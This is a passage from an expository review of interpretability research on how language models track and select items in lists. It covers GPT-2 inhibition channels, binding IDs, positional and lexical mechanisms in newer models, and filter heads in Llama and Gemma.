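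### From two names to many objects

In a steering experiment, Merullo and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control the choice between two names. A negative multiple of component 8.10.1 made the mover head avoid the first name, and a positive multiple made it avoid the second. They also shifted the mover head's attention away from a name by intervening one step earlier, adding the duplicate-token signal at that name's position just before the inhibition heads read it.

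One direction was not enough for more than two objects. Scaling a single component moved the mover head's attention to either the first or the last object, because moving along a line favors the objects at its ends. The objects in between behaved as if they were all at the same point on the line.

Merullo and colleagues then varied three components together, setting each to every multiple of 10 from −100 to 100. This gives 21 values per component and 9,261 combinations. For each combination, they ran all 250 prompts for a given list length and recorded which list position the mover head attended to most on average. That is about 2.3 million runs per list length, or around 12 hours on one graphics processor.

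The result is a three-dimensional map in which each point is labeled with a position in the list. When the list is short, the map is orderly, with large regions for the first and last objects and a wedge between them for each object added. The objects vary across prompts, so a region labeled "third" selects the third position, whichever object is there. The signal is therefore a pointer in the sense used earlier.

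As the list grows, the wedges for the middle objects squeeze together, and at about nine or ten objects they are small and start to fragment. There is no clean threshold, though. An appendix shows the maps for 3 to 10 objects and for 20, and Merullo and colleagues describe the space as very well structured except at eight and ten objects, where irregular patches appear.

The study is inconsistent about which three components were varied. The text lists the top three inhibition components as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10, but another figure uses 8.6.10 as a control, a component that should have no effect on which name the mover head avoids. The text also explains that head 7.3 was left out because deleting its component had the least effect. That would leave one component from each of the other three heads, so "8.6.10" is probably a slip for 8.10.1. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the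 code first.

### Small regions or a badly aimed pointer?

Merullo and colleagues believe that GPT-2's trouble with long lists has two causes. The model has learned this map but often fails to reach the right part of it unaided, and a long list leaves too small a region for each object. In the first case, GPT-2 fails to form the right pointer because it writes a signal that falls in the wrong region. In the second, the regions are so small or broken up that even a nearly correct pointer can make the mover head attend to the wrong object.

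On short lists, GPT-2's errors seem to come from the pointer. With three objects the regions are large, yet GPT-2 is wrong 36% of the time, and setting the channel by hand removes more than half of these errors. Accuracy then drops by about 13 points between three objects and four, long before the regions break up. If fragmentation were the main problem, accuracy should stay steady until the list has about eight objects and then fall sharply.

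Fragmentation may well add to the errors on longer lists, but the map is weaker evidence for a fixed limit than it looks. It has three dimensions partly because that is easy to display. Each of the four inhibition heads can write to a 64-dimensional subspace, but the sweep varied only one direction in each of three heads, assuming the third component is 8.10.1. Two objects crowded together in the map could be well separated along a direction the sweep didn't vary. The deletion experiments make this a real possibility, since the best-connected components accounted for less than half of the inhibition effect even on the two-name task.

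The numbering of the points also doesn't show how decisive the choice is. A point belongs to the fifth object when that object gets the most attention on average, even if it is only slightly ahead of the fourth. Some of the fragments could be areas where several objects are nearly tied, and there the model would need a larger score gap, not necessarily more room. Merullo and colleagues add that their range of −100 to 100 may not be the best one.

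Finally, the values in the sweep are artificial. The map shows where the mover head attends when researchers set the three components to given values, but not which values those components take when GPT-2 processes a shopping list. To tell the two faults apart properly, researchers would have to plot the model's own activations on the map and count how often they fall in the right region. If they fall there and GPT-2 still answers wrongly, that would be evidence of a problem later in the model.

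### Can such an intervention mislead?

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised the objection that changing a few directions may work through a pathway the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. For an input x, the hidden units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus the third, so it equals x. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

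The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the run with input 1 and (5, 0, 5) in the run with input 5. If we swap only the third unit's value from the second run into the first, we get (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as we should. If we instead swap along the diagonal between the first and second units, we get (3, 2, 1). The two runs differ along this diagonal because their first units differ, and the swap spreads that difference over both units. The output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. From the output alone, the diagonal seems to carry the signal, although neither of its units does in normal operation.

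Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. Each transformer layer contains attention heads and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. It has 3,072 hidden units and outputs 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect the output. Yet the researchers trained a single direction in this MLP that seemed to control which name the model preferred. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

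They used two measures. The fractional logit difference decrease, or FLDD, compares the model's preference for the right name before and after the swap:

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after) / (logit difference before)

This measure is 0% if nothing changes and 100% if the preference disappears. A value above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Interchange accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model outputs the other name.

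The fourth row of the table lists the channel swap among the results of Makelov and colleagues. Merullo and colleagues used this swap to answer the objection.

| What the researchers swapped | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The misleading direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
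| The inhibition channel | 97.5% | 35% |
| The direction to which the mover heads' attention is most sensitive | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The whole residual stream at the last token, after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A direction in that stream, trained to change the answer | 140.7% | 74.8% |

GPT-2's logit difference on this task averages about 3.5, so the model gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. An FLDD of 97.5% means that the difference falls to about 0.1, which makes the two names almost equally likely. The swap can therefore nearly erase the average difference and still change the answer in only 35% of cases.

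Merullo and colleagues compare their result with a baseline of −8% and 0%, which comes from swapping the whole layer-8 MLP. That MLP hardly matters in this circuit, so almost any working channel would beat the baseline. The misleading direction is a more demanding comparison, at 46.7% and 4.2%, and the inhibition channel still does far better. Swapping the entire residual stream at the last token changes the answer only 54.8% of the time, so 35% looks better than it would against an ideal of 100%. But the trained direction at the bottom of the table does much better than the channel, so a good deal of the signal seems to travel outside the three components.

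The location of the swap also matters, because information can bypass swapped activations in the MLP through the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem, since everything that earlier layers send to later ones at that position must pass through it. They checked this by removing the part of their trained direction that the three main mover heads cannot read. FLDD fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, whereas the comparable test on the misleading direction removed most of the effect. They also found that the inhibition heads write along the trained direction. This is independent support for the channel, because they found the direction without using the decomposition of weights.

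Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider directions that combine active and inactive parts a normal part of how networks represent information. They apply the removal test to the three-unit network and find that even the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal, would fail it. Swapping along the part of that unit's direction that can affect the output gives 1.8 instead of 5.

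That example, however, depends on whether the leftover direction, which is shorter than the original, is scaled back to length one. Wu and colleagues do not rescale it, although they note that Makelov and colleagues do. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The misleading diagonal then passes too, because only one direction can affect the output in such a small network. The toy network therefore does not show whether the test is fair.

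Wu and colleagues' other criticism is more relevant to GPT-2. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and report that their own method has reached about 85% on a reasoning task in another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because several parts of a model can share a signal, so changing one part may shift the preference a lot without changing the answer. The inhibition channel scores higher than the misleading direction on both measures, so that result holds whichever measure is better. But judged by interchange accuracy, the stricter measure, the channel falls well short of a complete account of how GPT-2 chooses between two names.

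The swap is also limited evidence for the map of the shopping lists, because it uses values that occur on actual two-name prompts, while the sweep inserts values from a fixed grid on prompts with up to 20 objects. Merullo and colleagues did not repeat the swap with longer lists, for instance by taking the channel's contents from a prompt whose third object is missing and inserting them into one whose seventh is missing. So the evidence that GPT-2 relies on these three directions is much stronger for two candidates than for ten.

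### Larger models

Merullo and colleagues also ran the Laundry List task on GPT2-XL, OPT-2.7B, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B, on lists of up to 20 objects. All four lose accuracy as the list grows, but more slowly than the smaller models. Pythia-6.9B does best, and its accuracy stays high up to about ten objects.

This seems to conflict with the previous section, where the five Pythia models between 410 million and 12 billion parameters had k* values of only 3 to 6. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since Ravulapalli and Chadha's task requires binding, while the shopping list task only requires the model to detect which objects have appeared twice. The two studies also use different criteria, and "strong" describes a curve rather than a threshold.

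These curves do not show that the larger models are limited by the capacity of a three-dimensional channel, because Merullo and colleagues did not trace the mechanism in any of the four. They expect bigger models to develop mechanisms with more capacity and do not claim that scaling cannot solve the problem. They also leave open whether such models use a different mechanism altogether.

They did find a similar circuit in a second small model, Pythia-160M. It has one inhibition head, 6.6, which influences a mover head mainly through a single component. Pythia's developers released copies of the model from 144 points in its training, so the researchers could also track how the component developed. Adding the finished component to earlier copies strengthened their inhibition signal. Low-dimensional inhibition is therefore not unique to GPT-2, but this evidence comes from a task of choosing between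 two names, and there is no map of list positions for Pythia.

The method is harder to extend to newer models because of how they encode position. GPT-2 adds a position code to each token's vector at the start. Pythia and most current models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position (RoPE). This rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so they no longer form a single QK matrix that can be multiplied with an earlier head's output, and the composition score between an inhibition head and a mover head has no clean definition. Merullo and colleagues suggest using the query and key matrices separately, but did not try it. In Pythia-160M, they identified the inhibition component by running the model and deleting components one at a time.

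## How do newer models keep track of which item is which?

To answer a question like "What does Ann love?" after a list of people and their favorite foods, a model needs a binding between "Ann" and the right food. GPT-2's method of ruling out repeated words doesn't help with this. RoPE makes it hard to read connections between heads directly from the weights, so most researchers who study binding in newer models edit or swap activations instead. They use open models such as LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen, whose activations anyone can change.

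### A label shared by linked items

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, called a binding ID. "Alice" and "France" carry label 0, while "Bob" and "Thailand" carry label 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's label.

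They also proposed that the label is a vector added to the code for the word itself:

activation at "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + b(1)

If this is right, subtracting the average activation of countries in first place from the average of countries in second place cancels out the countries and leaves b(1) − b(0). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two labels. The share of answers that matched the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping only the people's labels had the same effect. Swapping both brought the share back to at least 97%, because the people's labels then matched their countries' again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

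The labels are partly interchangeable between tasks. On prompts with three people and countries, the task's own vectors gave 88% accuracy, vectors from a task about fruit gave 80%, vectors from a task with short biographies gave only 47%, and random vectors gave about 31%. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task that a model solved without such labels.

Mixtures of two labels often work as labels too, as long as the labels in use are far enough apart. When two labels were close together, accuracy fell towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. This could limit list length, because if all the labels have to fit into a bounded region, a longer list leaves less room between them. But Feng and Steinhardt tested only two and three pairs, so their results do not show how many labels fit.

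### Labels that follow the order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied what the label encodes. Their prompts paired seven objects with seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ...") and ended with a phrase such as "Box Z contains the". They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the activations at the box's name in this last phrase. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lined up along the main direction in the order the prompt introduced them. They called this order the ordering ID.

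To check that the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues pushed the activation for the first box along it in equal steps, each of which should move the answer one item down the list. In one example, the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The model's answers after one to six steps were stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, so it repeated the map and skipped the coat. Two other examples in the paper also have one repeat and one skipped item each. Dai and colleagues' explanation is that each item occupies a stretch along the direction, so a step of fixed size can end in the same stretch or jump over the next one.

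In GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues found that scaling a single component moved the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. In Llama2-7B, Dai and colleagues could select most of seven items, although imperfectly, by shifting activations along a single direction. Merullo and colleagues took their directions from the weights, while Dai and colleagues used the direction along which the activations were already spread out.

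Feng and Steinhardt had found that token position hardly matters. They edited the position codes so that the activations for the two people moved past each other, and the answers barely changed. This is consistent with a label that records order, because the model has already stored the label in the activation before the edit. Dai and colleagues also added filler words before the list, which changed every item's token position but not its place in the order. The value along their direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with token position.

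However, the direction still tracked the order of mention almost as well when Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated. The model seems to number items whether or not they belong together, and it can then use matching numbers to bind them.

Seven pairs is still a short list, and *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026) tests binding IDs with only two.

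### One swap, three possible answers

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked whether order is still enough when the list has up to 20 groups of linked items. They studied nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their ten tasks involved things such as objects in boxes, musicians at a festival and variables in a program. They tested all nine models on two of the tasks, and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten.

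A model could find the answer in three ways. The positional mechanism identifies Ann's group as the second one and retrieves the food from that group. The lexical mechanism uses the word "Ann" to find the food bound to it. The reflexive mechanism uses an already obtained pointer that leads directly to the food's own token.

On an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same food. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed an interchange intervention in which they lead to different ones. It uses two prompts with the same four people and foods in different arrangements:

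| Part of the prompt | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Joe loves ale | Ann loves ale |
| Group 2 | Ann loves pie | Joe loves jam |
| Group 3 | Pete loves jam | Pete loves pie |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Ann love? | What does Tim love? |

The researchers run the model on the first prompt and save the residual stream at the last token. They save it at a layer where the model has gathered the information it needs but has not yet retrieved the answer. Then they run the model on the second prompt and overwrite the same part of the stream with the saved values. The resulting answer shows which information the model used.

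| What the model uses from the first prompt | Where it leads in the second prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: the second group | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical: the word "Ann" | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| None of it | Tim loves tea | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?" A transformer reads from left to right, so when it processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet seen "tea". It therefore cannot mark "Tim" as the person who loves tea, and a later search for such a mark would fail. Instead, the model can copy a pointer to "Tim" onto the later word "tea". When the question mentions "tea", the model retrieves the pointer and follows it to "Tim".

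At this layer, the last token holds a pointer to the answer "pie", not the word itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing the food in the first prompt to "cod", which appears nowhere in the second. After the swap, the model did not answer "cod", which is consistent with its having received a pointer to a word that wasn't there. When they made the swap one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it was able to name a food from outside the prompt.

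Blocking attention in Gemma-2-2B gave further support. When the answer came before the question's key word in the list, as in "Who loves tea?", the key word in the question had to attend to its earlier mention. Blocking this link and the one to the token after the earlier mention cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came after the key word, as in "What does Tim love?", accuracy was still 90% with the key word in the question blocked from attending to any listed item, so the word itself was enough to start the search.

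### Twenty groups

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determines the answer when it points to the first or last group. When it points to a middle group, it accounts for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms account for many of the rest. The lexical mechanism has the most influence when the answer is the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when the answer is the first.

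Some answers match none of the three predictions. Most of these come from groups near the one the positional signal indicates, and they become rarer with distance from it. The signal therefore seems to narrow the choice to a range of nearby groups rather than a single group. The pattern is similar across all nine models, and it held when the wording varied from group to group. In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism was stronger in the larger models.

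Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for every list length from 3 to 20. Position had a strong effect at both ends of the list at every length, but its effect in the middle weakened as the list grew. This explains how earlier studies with two or three pairs could find a purely positional mechanism, because lists that short have at most one item in the middle.

The activations change in the same way. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read a group's number from them, using lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but the middle ones overlapped, and the numbers were harder to read in longer lists. This decline suggests that the labels move closer together or become noisier as the list grows. If their spacing stayed the same, adding groups to the end should barely affect how easily a classifier can tell the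 fifth from the sixth. The regions that shrank in GPT-2 were also those for the middle objects.

A model can still answer correctly when its positional signal is weak, because ordinary prompts do not contain the conflict that the swap creates. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal point to the same answer as the lexical or reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave that answer. Its accuracy before any attention-blocking was 98%. The 20% figure therefore measures how much the model relies on position, not its accuracy on middle items.

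When the other two mechanisms fail, the blur should lead a model to confuse the right item with a nearby one. But a blur around the right place would not explain why some models in the diagnosis test took most of their answers from the first fifth of a list of 160 items. That looks like a separate bias towards early items.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues next built a formula to predict how likely the model is to pick each group after a swap. Let p, l and r be the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The score of group i is

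Yᵢ = w · N(i; p, σ²) + u(l) · [i = l] + v(r) · [i = r]

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The first term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on group p, so it raises the scores of that group and its neighbors. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, which means that the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of one group only. The weights u and v depend on which group that is. The width σ also varies with position:

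σ = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ

A wider curve is flatter and lower. A group next to p gets 61% of p's increase when σ = 1 and 95% when σ = 3, but p's increase at σ = 3 is a third of what it is at σ = 1. The fitted curve is narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

For a list of 20 groups, p, l and r can take 8,000 combinations of values. The researchers ran 150 swaps for each combination and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and tested it on half of the rest. The formula has only 44 adjustable numbers, too few to store the data.

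They scored the predictions by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. The table gives Gemma-2-2B's average scores on the music task, over questions about the first, second and third item of a group.

| Version of the formula | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms, with a Gaussian for position | 0.95 |
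| All three, with position pointing to exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Gaussian position alone | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive mechanisms only | 0.67 |
| The same probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position alone, pointing to exactly one group | 0.44 |

The bottom row is the older view, in which the model looks up one exact position. It does worse than a uniform guess because it puts all its probability on one group, so it is badly wrong whenever the model picks another. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, the older view did about as well as a uniform guess, and the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.94.

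Position is more useful than the comparison of 0.95 with 0.44 suggests. Position alone reaches 0.76 once the formula allows for the blur, so much of the older view's failure comes from treating position as exact. The formula predicts averages over many prompts in which the three signals conflict, which is easier than predicting individual answers. Because the researchers fitted it to lists of 20, it also doesn't show how the blur widens as n grows, which one would need to calculate a capacity.

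### More items or more text?

Here too, the prompt grows with the list, and the extra text could be what blurs the positional signal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by padding lists of 3 to 19 groups until each prompt was as long as one with 20. They used filler sentences like "this is a known fact", which introduce nothing for the model to keep track of. The model handled each padded list much as it handled the unpadded list with the same number of groups, so the main cause was the number of items rather than the length of the prompt, at least at these lengths. Even the 20-group prompts probably have no more than a few hundred tokens, because the groups are short clauses.

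A second experiment, on Gemma-2-2B with the boxes task, used far more filler. The researchers kept 20 groups and put up to 500 tokens between consecutive groups, for a total of about 10,000. The mix of mechanisms changed little until the prompt was about ten times its original length. After that, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the model relied slightly more on position or gave answers near the indicated position.

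The positional signal also became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, it had almost disappeared for groups in the first half of the list, except the very first, but it remained stronger in the second half. Adding items thus seems to make the positional signal less precise in the middle of the list. Adding a lot of text seems to weaken the lexical signal that would otherwise make up for this, and also to make the positional signal less precise for early items.

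Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this combination may explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long text less reliably than from either end. Their account is plausible, because only items near the start or end still have a sharp positional signal when the lexical one fades. However, the padding experiment tested one small model on one task, and it measured which mechanism the model follows when the two conflict, not how often it misses middle items. It also cannot show whether newer commercial models that no longer have this weakness have sharper positional signals or a lexical mechanism that keeps working over more text.

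The form of the prompt may matter as well. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar effect in Gemma models, where an instruction to remove an object from one box also lowered the scores of objects in other boxes. This effect mostly vanished when the prompt began with two solved examples, which may have led the models to use a different mechanism.

### Models that rely less on position

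The nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* all apply RoPE the same way in every layer, but many newer models do not. In some, most layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and the layers that attend to the whole text encode position differently or not at all. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the three-way swap on 22 open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3, with 20 groups in each prompt.

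The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in all 13 models with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 in all nine with mixed designs. The two groups don't overlap, but the gap between them is small. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional share was 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three versions of a 665-million-parameter model trained with the same settings. Limiting half of the layers to a short window did not lower the ratio. Also removing RoPE from the other half cut it from 0.30 to 0.14. A classifier using the activations could identify an item's place in the list 95% of the time in the first version but only 83% in the third. It could identify which object went with each box about 99% of the time in both.

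This is good evidence that position codes affect the mechanism, but it does not explain every model in the larger comparison. Gemma 3 also relies less on position, even though it uses RoPE in all its layers, with different settings for the short-window layers and the others. In the small models, limiting the window without removing RoPE did not reduce reliance on position.

Relying on content is less accurate when candidates resemble each other. Enouen and Galhotra hid four values in a long text, each under a key of four hyphenated words, and asked for one of them. When the keys had no words in common, the small model with RoPE throughout was right 97% of the time, and the one with RoPE only in its short-window layers was right 88% of the time. When the keys shared two of their four words, the scores fell to 85% and 57%. Both cases had four candidates, so the drop comes from similarity, not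 list length. On tasks that required several values at once, with no need to reject competing keys, the model with RoPE only in its short-window layers did much better than the other, scoring 81% against 35% on one of them.

Training data can also affect whether a model keeps track of items by position or by content. In *Seeing to Generalize*, a February 2026 study with up to eight objects, models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while models also trained on images relied mainly on content, even when the input was text.

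### A grid of entities and relations

The lists so far had one order, from first to last. Ordinary text often says several things about each of several people or objects, so a model has to keep track of both who or what is being described and what is said about it. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied this case in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. In one of its texts, a boot is manufactured in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India. A radio and a chair are each paired with four other countries. Every country has two index numbers, one for the product and one for the relation. "Jordan" is at (1, 2), because it goes with the first product and the second relation.

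Dai and colleagues had another language model rewrite these descriptions as short stories, 1,000 for each of five topics. They used partial least squares, a regression method that finds the directions in the activations that best predict given numbers. In a middle layer, two to five directions out of 4,096 were enough to predict both index numbers almost perfectly. Plotted along the top two directions, the activations formed a rough grid, with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

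The researchers then moved the activations of individual answers towards 10,000 points sampled on this plane. Each answer's logit was highest when its activation was in its own cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Further out, the model switched to predicting another answer.

They also steered activations in the question, which they posed as an analogy ("table to Australia, brush to?") so that the wording didn't reveal the relation. If the table is manufactured in Australia, the answer is the country where the brush is manufactured, China in their example. Moving the activation at "Australia" one step along the relation axis, from manufacturing to design, shifts the model towards France, where the brush was designed. Across all five topics and in both models, such shifts lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the intended one. Steering the entity index,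 or either index at the last token, had similar effects.

As a control, they disturbed the activations either within the grid's subspace, which sharply reduced accuracy, or along random directions, which hardly affected it. This control is fairly weak, since a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space probably carries little that the model needs for any purpose. The steering results are stronger evidence because steering changes the answer in a predictable way.

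The grid resembles the item regions in GPT-2 in that both are low-dimensional maps where a region stands for a place in the prompt's structure, regardless of which word is there. The newer study sampled points within the range of the learned subspace, whereas the GPT-2 sweep used a fixed range of artificial values. The maps also describe different parts of the process. GPT-2's regions show where a mover head attends when the last token carries a given signal, while the grid shows the labels on the items themselves.

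A second axis could make long lists easier to handle. To tell 12 items apart on a single line, a model needs 12 distinguishable steps, but on a grid it needs only three in one direction and four in the other. This would help only with lists that have a grid structure. Even with 12 cells, some were missing from the two-dimensional map for some topics because the logit curves of several answers overlapped. Dai and colleagues think further dimensions would separate them.

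The cells also reflect meaning. Answers for similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", were closer together in the subspace than answers for dissimilar ones. Similar items could therefore be harder to separate in a list of any length, although the study did not measure whether the models confused them more often.

It did not test growing lists either. The main texts always have three entities and four relations. A further test used texts with different patterns, containing between four and ten answers, and a regression could still predict the index numbers easily. But these texts never had more than three entities, and the test did not measure how often the models answered correctly. It is therefore unknown whether the cells would shrink and overlap with 20 entities, as the positional labels do in *Mixing Mechanisms*, or spread into more dimensions.

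## Can attention select an item by its properties instead of its place?

Most of the pointers in the last two sections stand for a place in a list, such as "the third object" or "the second group". Many requests instead describe the item, such as asking for the fruit in a list of bus, peach, scooter, phone and pen, and the model has to work out which one fits. If a head can search for the description directly, the model does not need a different signal for every position. The lexical mechanism, which finds Ann's food through the word "Ann", already selects by content, but it requires the question to repeat a word from the list.

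### A criterion in the query

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how Meta's Llama-3.3-70B handles such requests. Their prompts list a few items and end with an instruction such as "Find the fruit in the options presented above." At the final token, certain heads in the middle layers attend mainly to the fruit in the list, such as a peach. The researchers call them filter heads, after the programming operation that keeps only the list items that pass a test.

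The researchers used an interchange intervention to find out what these heads' queries contain. One prompt asks for the fruit in its list, and another asks for the vehicle in a different list that also contains a fruit. They saved a head's query at the end of the fruit prompt and inserted it at the end of the vehicle prompt, leaving the second list's keys unchanged. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit, as it should if the query encodes "is this a fruit?".

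Moving one head's query often didn't change the model's answer, partly because the other filter heads were still selecting for a vehicle. The researchers gave every head in the model an on/off switch and trained the switches on 1,024 examples. Training rewarded settings where the moved queries raised the logit of the second list's fruit above those of the other items, and it penalized each head that was switched on. This left 79 heads switched on, fewer than 2% of the total. One head in layer 35 raised the fruit's logit by 3.5 on its own, and the next strongest raised it by 1.4.

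Moving all 79 queries together made the fruit the model's top choice among the second list's items in 86% of 512 test cases. The table gives this success rate for other criteria and for Gemma-2-27B, where the researchers repeated the search for heads. In both models, they chose the heads using only object types.

| Criterion | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% | 82% |
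| Person's profession | 84% | 77% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% | 41% |
| Person's nationality | 50% | 31% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% | 2% |

The heads evidently search by meaning rather than sound. Scores for countries may be middling because the model has not yet recalled the relevant fact when it processes a name. When the prompt began by telling Llama to recall each person's nationality, the success rate rose from 50% to 63%.

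The criterion also works across languages. In Gemma, queries from English prompts succeeded in 82% of cases on Spanish lists, 78% on French, 84% on Hindi and 85% on Thai. Putting the items in a bulleted list instead of on a single line made little difference.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether a query holds a criterion, such as being a fruit, or the answer from the first list, such as a plum, which could also lead the head to a similar item like a peach. They ruled out most of the second explanation by taking queries from prompts that asked for a fruit but listed none, which still worked 80% of the time. When they added a query for fruit to a query for vehicles, the sum selected whichever of the two was on a new list in 65% of cases. They also moved the query while exchanging the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item 78% of the time, so the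 keys hold the properties that the query is matched against.

Llama needs these heads for the task. When the researchers stopped all 79 from reading the list at the final token, accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. The researchers also found filter heads for counting the items of a given type and for checking whether there are any, but disabling those heads hardly hurt performance, so the model must have other ways of doing these tasks.

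Position still affects which item the model picks. When a moved query failed, the model sometimes picked the item in the answer's position in the original list. Averaging queries over prompts with the answer in different positions raised success by 7 to 10 points, and the main results above include this correction. Models were also less accurate when they had to pick the first of several matching items. Llama-3.1-8B found the only item of a type 98% of the time, but the first of several 51% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 99% and 78% of the time, respectively.

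### Marking items while reading them

In all these prompts, the question came after the list. Putting the question first barely changes accuracy, which is 99.3% either way for Llama-3.3-70B. But moving the filter heads' queries from one question-first prompt to another almost never works. In Gemma, it succeeds 5.5% of the time.

When the question comes before the list, a transformer can check whether each item matches as it processes the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that it stores the result in the item's own activations, as a mark meaning "this one matches". At the end, it only has to find the marked item. When the question comes last, the model can't mark items this way because it processes them before it reaches the question.

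They tested this by replacing each item's activations with those for the same word in a neutral text, which keeps the word's meaning but removes any mark. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came before the items, but only to 96% when it came after them.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also planted a mark on a wrong item. In their example, the list is watch, peach, truck, monkey and knife, and the question asks for the vehicle. To mark the monkey, they replaced its activations with those from a prompt that asked for an animal. They replaced each other item's activations with those from a prompt in which that item was not the answer. Finally, they replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt asking for a fruit. When they made this last replacement in the early or middle layers, the model tended to choose the monkey, which answered neither question. When the question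 came after the list, the planted mark had almost no effect.

The two methods can run at the same time. In Llama, queries taken from question-first prompts still worked in 40% of question-last prompts, so the model forms the search criterion in question-first prompts even though it relies mainly on marks there.

### What should happen on longer lists?

Selecting an item by position requires another distinguishable value for each item added to the list. A query for a fruit or for the marked item can stay the same whether the list has five items or five hundred. The blur that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found between groups in the middle of a list therefore doesn't necessarily limit either kind of query.

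Accuracy could still fall, because each added candidate adds another chance of a mistake. Suppose each wrong item has a 1% chance of looking enough like a match to mislead the model, independently of the others. A list of five has no such item 96% of the time, but a list of 100 has none only 37% of the time. While mistakes are rare, this is roughly the c = 1 case of the odds formula from the section on accuracy. A model could follow that curve without reaching any capacity limit, so we can't tell from the curve's shape alone that the pointer space is full.

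The two methods should have different weaknesses. Filter heads use keys that the model computes before it reads the question, so the keys must already contain whatever property the question needs. Marking avoids this, which could help when the items are long and detailed. But the question gets further away with each item, and the model cannot change an item's mark after reading the next one. Finding the cheapest item by marking would therefore be hard, because it requires comparing each item with later ones.

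There is little evidence on how well either method works on longer lists. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that moved queries still succeeded close to 80% of the time with seven wrong items in the list. This result covers lists of up to eight items, and it measures control over the model's choice, not the model's ordinary accuracy. They don't report results for marking by list length.

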